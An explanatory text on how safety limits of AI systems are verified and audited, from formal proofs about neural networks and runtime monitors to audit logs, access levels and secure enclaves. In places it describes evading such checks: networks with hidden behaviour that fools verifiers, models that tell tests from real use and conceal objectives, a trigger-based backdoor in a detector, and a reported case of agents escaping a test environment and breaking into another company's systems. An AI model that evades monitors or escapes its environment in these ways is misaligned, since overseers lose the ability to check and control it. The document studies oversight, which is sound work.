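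Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate by 2 metres per second squared and brakes by at least 4, and the front car brakes by at most 8. The distance is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 40.4 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
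| The rear car takes 0.7 seconds to respond | 46.7 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 2 m/s² | 95.5 m |

We can prove by induction that a car using this rule never hits the one in front. There is no collision while the gap is at least the minimum. When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it may not start again until the gap is safe. The formula leaves enough room for this response, so the car gets through each dangerous period without a collision and begins the next one from a safe gap. The invariant is that the rear car can still stop in time, which remains true even when the gap is below the minimum. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, uses this invariant.

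When several cars are nearby, the controller calculates a limit on its own acceleration for each of them and applies the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes an accident, under a mathematical interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care. RSS does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop another driver from swerving into it.

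The invariant is reliable only if its declared assumptions hold. If a car is following 40.4 metres behind another and the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared, the rear car may be 5 metres short of the gap it needs and hit the front car at about 23 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails in this case. Assuming that the front car can stop instantly would solve the problem but reduce traffic flow. If cars are 5 metres long, a lane carries about 1,590 an hour with gaps of 40.4 metres, but about 1,020 with the 65.4-metre gaps this assumption requires. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulation to set these parameters. That makes sense because the choice trades road capacity against other people's safety, and choosing an acceptance threshold involves a similar trade-off.

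*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) raises the harder problem that conditions vary too much for a single worst-case assumption. A following distance long enough for an icy hill would make the car intolerable on dry pavement. A change in the environment can also make a situation unsafe even when every driver obeys the rules. A car 40.4 metres behind another on a dry road is safe, but if it reaches a patch of ice that halves its braking, it needs 95.5 metres. To keep the invariant, it would have had to detect the ice in advance. A provider can declare a lower braking figure for winter, but the guarantee then depends once again on a failure rate, in this case how often the car estimates road conditions wrongly.

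### Proving a property of a neural network

RSS constrains a controller from outside. The alternative is to prove that the learned component itself always behaves correctly over a stated range of inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Like PYCASX, the prototype uses neural networks to compress a table of advice. Its 45 networks need less than 3 megabytes, compared with more than 2 gigabytes for the table. Each network receives five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five options, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right.

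A verification tool searches for an input that violates a property, and proves the property if it can show that no such input exists. The search is hard because each of the network's ReLU nodes has two cases. A node passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so the 300 nodes in one ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every network as networks grow.

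Most current tools calculate bounds instead of checking every combination. Take a network with an input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden nodes, one computing ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x), whose output is their sum. Each node's value lies between 0 and 1, so the output is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1, so the tool splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or positive, the second node is zero and the output is at most 1. If x is negative, the first node is zero and the output is again at most 1, which completes the proof. On a real network, the tool splits only where the bounds are too loose.

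Katz and colleagues used an earlier method, which lets nodes temporarily break the ReLU rule, repairs them one by one, and splits a node into its two cases only after repeated repairs. They checked ten properties, including that the score for "clear of conflict" always stays below a fixed threshold when the other aircraft is distant and much slower (lower scores are better). They proved this for 41 of the 45 networks, which took about four and a half days of computing, and ran out of time on the other four. They also proved, for 42 networks, that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in defined situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead.

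Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks they report. The researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. They may well have been right, but a certifier should be wary when engineers drop a requirement after the system has failed it. Formal proof can also reveal behaviour that simulation misses. The system had already been through 1.5 million simulated encounters, and the search still found inputs that contradicted what its engineers expected.

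Verification tools have improved greatly since then. Researchers compare them in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports entries from eight teams. The 2026 competition ranked 13 tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that three tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to 47. One of the three, Vibecheck, came second overall. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent.

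The tools also handle much larger networks. In a 2026 test on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, the best tool settled 160 of 200 questions, even though the organisers had removed the easy ones. Levy and Perl's claim that formal proof becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons is therefore out of date.

For these image classifiers, the tools prove robustness around single photographs, and the results are still far from what a safety-critical detector needs, such as one for a brake that may miss only one pedestrian in 10,000. Ladner and colleagues report on networks that were trained to make proofs easier. One network classified 83.5% of small test photographs correctly, but the tool could prove for only 66.0% that the answer would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels,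 the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

Tools can prove forward invariance itself for small control tasks. One set of 12 questions in the 2026 competition covers systems with two to six state variables. A neural network serves as the barrier function, and the tool must check, for every state in a bounded region, whether the network's safe set excludes all forbidden states and whether the system always stays within that set. Three tools answered all 12, proving six and refuting six. Of these results, the six proofs come closest to certifying an invariant of a learned system. However, each proof relies on a model of how the system moves, and someone still has to show that the model matches the real system.

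### When the tool or the arithmetic is wrong

A certifier who accepts a proof must also trust the program that produced it. The 2026 competition deducted 150 points for a wrong answer and gave 10 for a right one, yet eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, the fourth-place tool had 94, and the worst had 955, largely because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

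A false claim that a property fails is easier to catch than a false claim that it holds, because the tool has to supply an input that breaks the property, and anyone can run the network on that input. A claim that the property holds comes with no such simple check, so some competition problems have known answers or deliberately hidden counterexamples. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output a proof that a separate program can check. A certifier should ask for such a proof, or at least for agreement between two tools that share little code.

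Rounding is another source of error. Proofs usually treat the network as a function of real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³. In double precision with rounding towards minus infinity, the answer is 0, but subtracting before adding gives 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so a network can give different outputs for the same input.

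Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that rounding in their verification tool left its results without a full guarantee. Szász and colleagues go further, objecting that even a perfectly calculated proof describes the theoretical network rather than the one running in the product. They built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only with a certain numerical precision or order of operations, and every verification tool they tested failed to detect it.

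How much this matters depends on whether the provider is honest. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false certificates from a tool that another team had formally verified. The tool bounds how fast a network's scores can change as the input changes, and certifies an image if, under that bound, no allowed change could erase the winning score's lead. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter. Murray found none at the standard limit, which is 0.3 for handwritten digits.

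Murray then altered the digit network by adding a huge constant in one layer and subtracting its effect in the next. In exact arithmetic the two cancel, and the network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the rounding errors grew about a millionfold, and 24 of the 9,549 certified test images had false certificates. In a similarly altered network for colour photographs, 7.9% of the certificates were false. Rounding therefore poses little risk in networks like these if the provider is honest, but a certifier can't assume honesty. Murray's own certifier adds a bound on the rounding error, takes milliseconds per image and rejects every certificate that the search had shown to be false. A proof assistant has checked the underlying theory, though not the Python program that applies it.

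### A simple controller that takes over

The second way to secure an invariant is to enforce it from outside the network, which requires no proof about the network itself. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the system while a simple monitor watches the state. If the system is about to leave the region from which a simple backup controller can still keep it safe, the monitor hands control to the backup. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, uses this method, under the name run-time assurance, to bound the behaviour of functions too complex to certify conventionally. Engineers prove the invariant for the monitor, the switch and the backup, which are small enough for ordinary software assurance. The network can be any size, and the provider can retrain it without repeating the proof.

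RSS could serve as such a monitor. A learned controller drives the car, ordinary software calculates the minimum distance many times a second, and a backup controller brakes when the gap falls below that minimum. The proof must include the time these steps take. If checking the distance and switching controllers add 0.2 seconds to the 0.5-second response time, the minimum distance rises from 40.4 to 46.7 metres.

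Ames and colleagues describe a version that corrects the learned controller instead of replacing it. In every cycle, a filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one that still satisfies the barrier condition. If the network outputs an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared and the condition requires braking by at least 2, the filter brakes by 2. If the proposed action already satisfies the condition, the filter doesn't change it. For systems with a suitable safe set, Ames and colleagues show that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so it does not rule out a safe set that some other controller could have maintained. Their basic filter assumes unlimited actuators, but a real filter is limited by what the brakes can do.

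Both designs need a safe backup action. An aircraft can level off or turn away, and a car can usually brake, but hard braking on a motorway may cause a crash behind it. Both designs also need reliable measurements, such as the gap to the car ahead, which radar can measure without machine learning. An alarm for inputs outside the domain can also trigger the switch, but its false alarms would then cause unnecessary braking.

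### Why perception escapes proof

ACAS Xu suits formal proof because its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "the other aircraft is closer than this distance and approaching from the left" as a few inequalities. By contrast, even the small images of 52 by 52 pixels in one of the competition's tests consist of 8,112 numbers, and no known formula separates the combinations that show a pedestrian from those that do not. This is the main objection to relying on proof for systems that perceive the world, and better verification tools do not remove it because they still need a property to prove.

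Researchers therefore prove a different property. In the test with those small images, which uses a simplified version of the object detector YOLO, the property is that at least one of the detector's boxes still predicts the same object, with enough confidence, after any small change to the pixels. Like other robustness proofs, a proof of this property covers only slight variations of an image that someone has already labelled.

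Another approach uses a generative model to define the concept. In a different set of competition problems, one network generates camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The tool treats the two as a single network with only five inputs (the distance and four numbers that vary the scene) and checks whether the estimate matches the chosen distance. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 questions, and in 12 of them the estimate could be too far off. This approach makes it possible to state a property about "a vehicle 20 metres ahead", but the proof covers only the vehicles that the generator produces, which may not include a trailer loaded with pipes.

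Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead divide the problem, proving the RSS driving rules and validating the sensors separately on recorded data. They argue that about 100,000 hours of recordings are enough to support a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour if redundant sensing systems work independently. Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason to doubt that assumption.

A proof that the brake applies fully whenever the detector reports a pedestrian is valuable because it rules out one kind of failure and lets the certifier concentrate on the detector. But a provider that advertised the brake as "formally verified" would mislead anyone who took this to mean that the system always detects pedestrians.

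### Guarantees for more general AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose extending this kind of assurance to far more capable systems with three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification. The guarantee may be quantitative, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm. RSS is a small example of this. Its world model is Newtonian mechanics with stated limits on acceleration and braking, its specification is that the car never runs into the one ahead, and its proof is the inductive argument.

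Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to a model of the world, not the world itself. Many of the most worrying threats, such as an AI helping someone design a pathogen, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model well enough, and nobody can obtain the necessary data about the starting conditions. Proponents of formal verification accept that their guarantees are relative to a world model. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can build adequate models for such broad tasks.

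The work that proofs require is becoming a weaker objection. Murray developed a machine-checked theory with the help of generative AI, which also wrote the certifier's code, and an AI coding agent produced one of the best verification tools. The objection about models and specifications remains. Engineers have a formula for a car's braking distance, but one optimistic parameter can still lead to a crash at 23 km/h. No comparable formula exists for "does not help to make a weapon". Formal guarantees are therefore most credible for narrow physical tasks, and a certifier should treat a guarantee about an AI's effects on society as a claim about someone's model of society.

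Existing certificates for language systems are correspondingly narrow. One competition test uses a filter that detects when a user asks whether a chatbot is a robot, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. Its developers collect rewordings of a question, convert each into a list of 30 numbers, and draw a box around these points. A verification tool then proves that the filter gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The filter has only 128 hidden nodes, and the proof does not cover the much larger model that converts sentences into numbers. A user can also phrase the question in a way that falls outside every box.

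*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) proposes controlling a generative model while it runs. Amo Alonso and Pavone point out that training alone cannot certify acceptable behaviour, because what is acceptable depends on the user, the task and the surroundings, and no training procedure can list these in advance. Their framework treats the model as four nested dynamical systems: the sequence of tokens, the layers that process it, the reply as it takes shape, and the conversation with the outside world. A feedback controller at each level could monitor the model's state and correct it, as a barrier filter does for a car, with a guarantee suited to that level.

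Vendors' assurances are not enough. A 2024 study found that leading legal research tools gave false information in 17% to 33% of cases, including products advertised as "hallucination-free", which is a claim of an invariant. But a controller for text needs a measurable quantity h, and properties such as truthfulness or harm are usually measured by another learned model. Suppose a controller is proven to keep a harm score below its limit at every step, but the model that calculates the score misses 1 harmful reply in 100. The invariant on the score would hold, yet of every 1,000 harmful replies the system was about to give, about 10 would still reach the user.

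## What makes a declared limit checkable by an outsider

A provider can test its emergency brake thoroughly and prove its invariant without giving a certifier any way to confirm either claim. Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can check a claim about a system from evidence, without trusting the provider. *AuditMAI* (2024) defines it more practically, as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant material that answers concrete audit questions, so someone has to write those questions first. A declared limit leads directly to a concrete question, such as whether the software commanded full braking within 10 milliseconds of the detector reporting a pedestrian less than 1.5 seconds from impact. Asking only whether the brake is safe would be too vague.

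*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes an audit, which is an evaluation somebody carries out, from auditability, which depends on how the provider designed the system and organised its work beforehand. For example, an auditor cannot check the detector's reports if the car never recorded them.

Transparency means disclosing information. A provider could publish the brake's code and weights without revealing which version ran in a particular car, and an auditor can check records that are never made public. Explainability means giving reasons for an output. A heat map of the pixels that most influenced the detector may help an engineer find a fault, but a certifier cannot use it to learn how often the detector misses people. Documentation is whatever the provider has written down, and it becomes useful evidence when an outsider can compare it with something the provider could not freely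 invent, such as a repeated test. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025) treats auditability as necessary but not sufficient for responsible use, since a fully auditable brake can still be bad.

### One collision, traced backwards

Suppose a car with the emergency brake is travelling at 40 km/h on a wet evening when a pedestrian steps out. The software commands full braking 0.9 seconds before the expected impact, but the car still hits the pedestrian at about 22 km/h. An investigator wants to know whether the provider broke a declared limit.

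The investigator starts with the operating log, which has to record on a single clock each pedestrian the detector reported, each braking command, any attempt to cancel a command, the car's speed, and the readings that show whether the car was inside its domain. If the detector first reported the pedestrian 0.91 seconds before impact, the software responded within one cycle and the invariant held, so the detector was late. If the report came at 1.4 seconds, the software should have braked by 1.39 and the invariant failed. Without the time of the report, the investigator can't tell which part failed. The log also needs several seconds of camera images to show whether the pedestrian was visible earlier or hidden behind a van, because the detector's reports don't include people it missed.

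The log must also identify the exact model and configuration, not just a version number. Engineers might have raised the confidence required to report a pedestrian from 50% to 70%, to reduce false braking, without changing the version number. The weights would be the same, but the car would brake later. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls for a record of the configuration in force at run time, including the rules and safeguards that the system loaded, because a package can silently load a reduced set of rules under its usual name. Without this record, the investigator cannot tell whether the car was running the system that the certifier approved.

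The next record is the test report for that version. It should state the domain, the encounters and misses in each condition, the number of misses allowed and when the provider fixed that number. It should also list every run, including abandoned ones. If the report lists 46,000 encounters without a miss, it supports the limit of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence. But if only 300 of those encounters were at night in the rain, the report supports a limit of only about 1 in 65 for those conditions, at the same confidence. A report that gave only the total would not show whether the brake works in conditions like those of the collision.

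The dataset record should give the source and date of each image, who labelled it, which part of the domain it covers, whether the provider used it for training or testing, and the reason for excluding any image. If the pedestrian was carrying an umbrella, the investigator can check whether the training data included people with umbrellas. Without this record, nobody can rule out that the provider tested the detector on images from the training set, which would inflate the score.

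A provider could also show auditors a clean dataset after training on a different one. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes a check for this. During training, the provider records hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the network's parameters and intermediate values. A verifier later loads a saved state, compares it with the hashes, repeats a block of training steps and checks that the results agree within a small numerical tolerance.

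The record of a requirement needs to include its exact wording at the time of approval, all earlier versions with their dates, the hazard the requirement addresses and the reasoning behind the number. Without the dated versions, an outsider cannot tell whether the provider chose the limit before seeing the results or, for example, relaxed it from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000 a week after the first test.

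The last record names the person who approved the threshold. It should include the date, the evidence that person had seen, any objections from colleagues and the person's authority to refuse. Without this record, the investigator cannot tell whether somebody knowingly accepted so few tests at night or never saw the figures. *Who Audits Whom* applies a similar rule to auditors. AI systems may produce hypotheses and evidence, but a named human with the authority to withhold the audit opinion must issue it.

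Traceability has to work forwards as well. If an engineer discovers that a contractor labelled 2,000 images badly, the provider should be able to list every model trained on them, every test that used them and every car that runs those models. Otherwise, the provider has to recall the whole fleet or guess which cars are affected.

### Making records hard to alter

After the collision, the provider has a motive to change 1.4 seconds to 0.91 in the log, because a late detection may fall within the permitted miss rate, but a broken invariant is always a breach. Engineers can make such a change detectable with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different file that produces the same string. In a chained log, each entry contains the hash of the previous entry, so changing one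 entry breaks the link to the next.

A provider that controls the whole log could still alter an entry and recalculate every later hash. The car or the provider therefore has to send the latest hash regularly to somebody else, such as the certifier or a public register. If the hash is sent every hour, the provider can secretly rewrite at most the last hour. The hash does not disclose the video or anything else in the log. If a chip in the car also signs each entry with its own key, an investigator can confirm which car produced the entry.

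*Who Audits Whom* grades evidence by which kinds of tampering would go undetected, and ranks an AI agent's own account of its actions lowest. Even evidence with the highest grade is protected only after the system has recorded it. If the clock is wrong or the software never logs cancelled commands, the record will preserve the error. Auditors therefore need to check the record periodically against an independent source, such as a second recorder on a test drive. They also need copies of important entries outside the provider's control, because a hash can reveal that an entry is missing but cannot restore it.

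### How much an outsider gets to see

| Access | What the outsider can examine | What this can settle about the brake | What the outsider still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Responses to chosen inputs | How often the detector misses people in the test scenes | That customers get the same system |
| Internal documents | Test reports, hazard analysis, incidents, approvals | Whether the provider recorded the limit before testing | That the documents match practice |
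| Model weights | Parameters and internal calculations | Whether a formal proof applies to this network | That the cars run these weights |
| Systems and staff | Live logs, training records, interviews | Which version the fleet runs, and whether engineers follow the procedure | That nobody has hidden a system or agreed on a false account |

Researchers call the first of these levels black-box access, and they call access to the weights white-box access. Grey-box access is in between and might include confidence scores or some internal values. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted third-party auditors have grey-box access, and outside researchers and users have only black-box access. Outsiders who check a company's claims therefore typically have less access to the system than the company does.

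In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found that more access helps with some questions more than others. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied the access, the number of queries and the size of the probe. In one task, which used 1,650 small classifiers, the probes estimated how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. The gap between groups is a property of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information. The same is true of the brake's miss rate, so a certifier checking it should usually ask for more encounters before asking for the weights.

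In another task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, which the researchers chose so that the false answer would be plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how likely they were to rate a random faked answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. The score was 0.50 with outputs alone, no better than chance, and rose to about 0.7 on average with access to all layers. These were toy classifiers with five inputs each, so the higher figure may not apply to a pedestrian detector. The 0.50 result is more general, because a plausible answer alone contains no sign of which input produced it.

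It also matters who decides what an outsider may see. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) warned that a third-party audit may in practice be no different from a self-audit if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences. A recent investigation partly fits this description. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers from the evaluation group METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that this was the only external investigation. It covered seven questions agreed in advance, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The findings may well be accurate, but outsiders cannot tell what a broader investigation would have found.

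### Can outputs alone support a certificate?

Levy and Perl argue that a certifier can rely on sampled outputs. A failure rate describes what a system does, so even a regulator without the expertise to examine a network's weights could measure it. Anyone can repeat the measurement, whereas documents about a company's procedures contain no testable predictions.

The argument works only for a claim about outputs within a stated domain, such as the brake's miss rate. Levy and Perl exclude fairness, explainability and behaviour outside the domain from their certificate. The sample also has to represent real use. They cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20% after minor formatting changes. They use this finding to criticise ordinary benchmarks, but it applies equally to any sample that leaves out such changes.

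"Outputs" here also includes more than a driver can observe. The proposed statistical tool needs the network's confidence scores and a way to feed altered images directly into the network, so the provider still has to cooperate. Goyal and colleagues treat access to such scores as going beyond access to outputs alone.

The weakest premise is that the system in use is the one that was tested and behaves as it did in the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected the test and cleaned the exhaust properly only then. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the scandal as an example of how companies can engineer their way through a test. More laboratory runs would not have exposed the cheating. A certifier can reduce this risk by buying cars anonymously and testing them on ordinary roads. It also needs some records, such as the hash of the software in the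 test report, to check that these cars run the software that was tested.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments now expect evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and has no catastrophic capabilities beyond a stated bound. They call assurance "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is too weak for the conclusion drawn, though the claim itself may still be true.

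Their first premise is that the rules demand such evidence. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments and compared the access that each seems to presuppose with the access independent evaluators can get. They call the difference the "audit gap". However, they checked only four of the 21 against the primary text, and they acknowledge that the ratings involve judgement and that a provider may meet a rule's literal requirements with its own documents. The review shows that governments want assurance about these dangers, but not that every rule requires proof of absence.

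The second premise is much stronger. A model that hides a property during testing produces the same record as a model that lacks it. This follows from logic alone, provided the model can tell a test from real use, and Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several companies could. The same problem can arise in a system that has no plans to conceal. Somebody could have trained a pedestrian detector to ignore anyone standing near a particular sticker, and if the sticker never appears in the tests, the tests won't detect the fault. Monitoring in service might catch it later, after somebody has been hurt.

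Their third premise is that evidence from inside the model could help where evidence from its behaviour cannot. Goyal and colleagues describe an auditing exercise in which a team with access to the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team with access only to outputs did not. Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that detected 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

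Experiments by Goyal and colleagues give reason for caution about this premise. They trained probes to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. For the kind of lie in the training data, training on 3,000 transcripts of replies without access to the model's internals gave a score of 0.90, while training on 100 transcripts with access to one internal layer gave 0.92. With all the layers and the most data, the score averaged 0.99, but it fell to 0.67 on other kinds of lies, and for one kind it was no better than chance on two models. A claim that a model never deceives has to cover kinds of deception nobody has anticipated, and these probes were least reliable on lies unlike those in their training data.

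Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that current methods for interpreting networks cannot close the gap. They propose a voluntary pilot that would combine evidence from a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the network, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent body would set minimum scores in advance, including 0.95 for the probe on scenarios not used to train it. A verifier would publish the result even if it was negative. Seth and Sankarapu think parts of this are feasible for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters but not yet for the largest models. If the pilot fails, they want governments to ask companies to support narrower claims.

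The two sides disagree less about the brake than their conclusions suggest. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests for bias, robustness within stated bounds and the presence of a capability. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 in a defined domain is the same kind of claim. For hidden objectives, Levy and Perl offer no test, and the alternative is unproven. A certifier should therefore accept sampling as evidence of a bounded failure rate, once it has confirmed which system it is testing. It should decline to certify that a model has no hidden objective, but it can ask for a limit that other components enforce, such as preventing the model from sending data outside the company's network without a person's approval.

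### Levels of assurance and expiry dates

Audit conclusions can sound alike even when the auditors had very different access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models:

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
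| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outputs, confidence scores and some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; extensive documents, log samples, staff interviews and some model internals | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
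| AAL-3, high | Several years; weights, training data and continuous monitoring | The company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Entirely new evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year |

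Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought that only the first could be achieved immediately, and that the top two might become possible in 2027 with enough investment. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Several of the group work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits, although the proposal also includes strict rules on conflicts of interest.

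The levels are useful mainly because readers can see what the auditors assumed. For example, if a certifier reports 46,000 encounters without a miss at the lowest level, the provider could have supplied a specially prepared car. At the second level, auditors would also repeat a sample of the tests and check that the cars on the road run the same software as the tested car.

Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to state the conditions under which it remains valid, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the way customers use the system. If any of these conditions changed materially, the certificate would automatically be suspended or downgraded until auditors had reviewed the change. Auditors might examine a company's safety culture once or twice a year and review each new release or serious incident as it happens, while software would monitor configuration changes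 continuously.

The brake's certificate could lapse if the hash of the weights or settings changes, if the supplier replaces the camera, or if scooter riders rise above 4% of encounters, just below the share at which the miss rate would exceed its limit. It could expire after 12 months regardless. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled which changes are large enough to matter. If every small update cancels the certificate, providers may delay useful repairs. Switching off the brake in every car on the day the certificate lapses could also do more harm than good. A better rule would give the provider a fixed time to justify the change or restore the approved version, much as a reactor's specifications allow a limited time to repair a failed part.

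### When the records cross company boundaries

A carmaker may buy the camera from one company and the detector from another, so the chain of records has to pass between companies. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed the literature on auditing how an AI system's parts work together and fit their surroundings. They searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. After removing duplicates and retracted papers, three reviewers screened titles and abstracts, then full texts. They kept 58 documents that dealt with an audit of an AI system and covered more than the model itself.

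Of these 58 documents, 38 proposed a new audit approach instead of applying an existing one. Only 26 used the word "auditor", often without saying what position or skills the auditor should have. Nearly three-quarters relied on internal auditing, and only 15 discussed involving outside vendors directly. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The documents named 33 qualities to assess, but Davis and colleagues found only three specific to integration: compatibility (in six documents), completeness (in five) and oversight (in four).

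The review is better evidence about research than about practice in car factories. It relied mainly on academic databases, left out standards from two major standards bodies, and does not cover the past two years. But the problems it found are relevant to the brake. Some audits claimed to assess a whole system but measured only its model, which would be like certifying the brake on the detector's score alone. Access often determined what auditors examined. One team that audited the hiring platform Pymetrics examined only one product because it could not get access to the others.

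A carmaker can avoid some of this through its contracts. It can require the detector's supplier to provide the hash and test report for every version, give notice before any update, and let the certifier inspect records that the carmaker may not see. Without such terms, the carmaker cannot complete the audit trail even if it discloses everything it has.

### Trade secrets and attested computation

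Providers have good reasons to resist giving outsiders access. They can invest enormous sums in a model's weights, and they cannot undo a leak. Goyal and colleagues point out that even query access can help a competitor copy a model or extract training data. Auditors also have reason to keep their test questions secret, because a provider that sees the questions can train its model on them.

Confidentiality agreements solve part of the problem. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) suggested giving independent auditors privileged, secured access to private information to check a developer's claims. Davis and colleagues note that companies in other industries also have trade secrets and still admit auditors. For example, under an international audit programme for medical devices, regulators have full access to the systems under audit. If a company refuses access without adequate justification,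 Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors may.

Attested computation offers a more technical solution. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. An audit inside one works roughly as follows:

1. The processor calculates a hash of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the results with a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
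2. The provider and the auditor each compare these hashes with those of software they have inspected. This works best if anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get an identical file.
3. If the hashes match, the provider sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted tests.
4. The enclave runs the tests and releases only the result that both sides agreed to disclose.

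*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) adds a signed public record that ties the result to hashes of the model, the test program and the test data. Another enclave that later runs the model can confirm that it is the audited version. The paper suggests that the operator of a self-driving car could use this in court to prove which model was driving at the time of an accident, though the car's own computer would need suitable hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a related service that Microsoft already offers for language models. Its published policy lists the approved versions of the model, the surrounding software and the standing instructions, so a change to any of them is detectable.

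Cost was a serious obstacle in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues. Their enclave could not use a graphics processor, and handling 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on ordinary graphics hardware. They also had to compress the model, which scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version. Newer graphics processors have built-in enclaves. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) put the computing overhead at less than 5% and consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck now.

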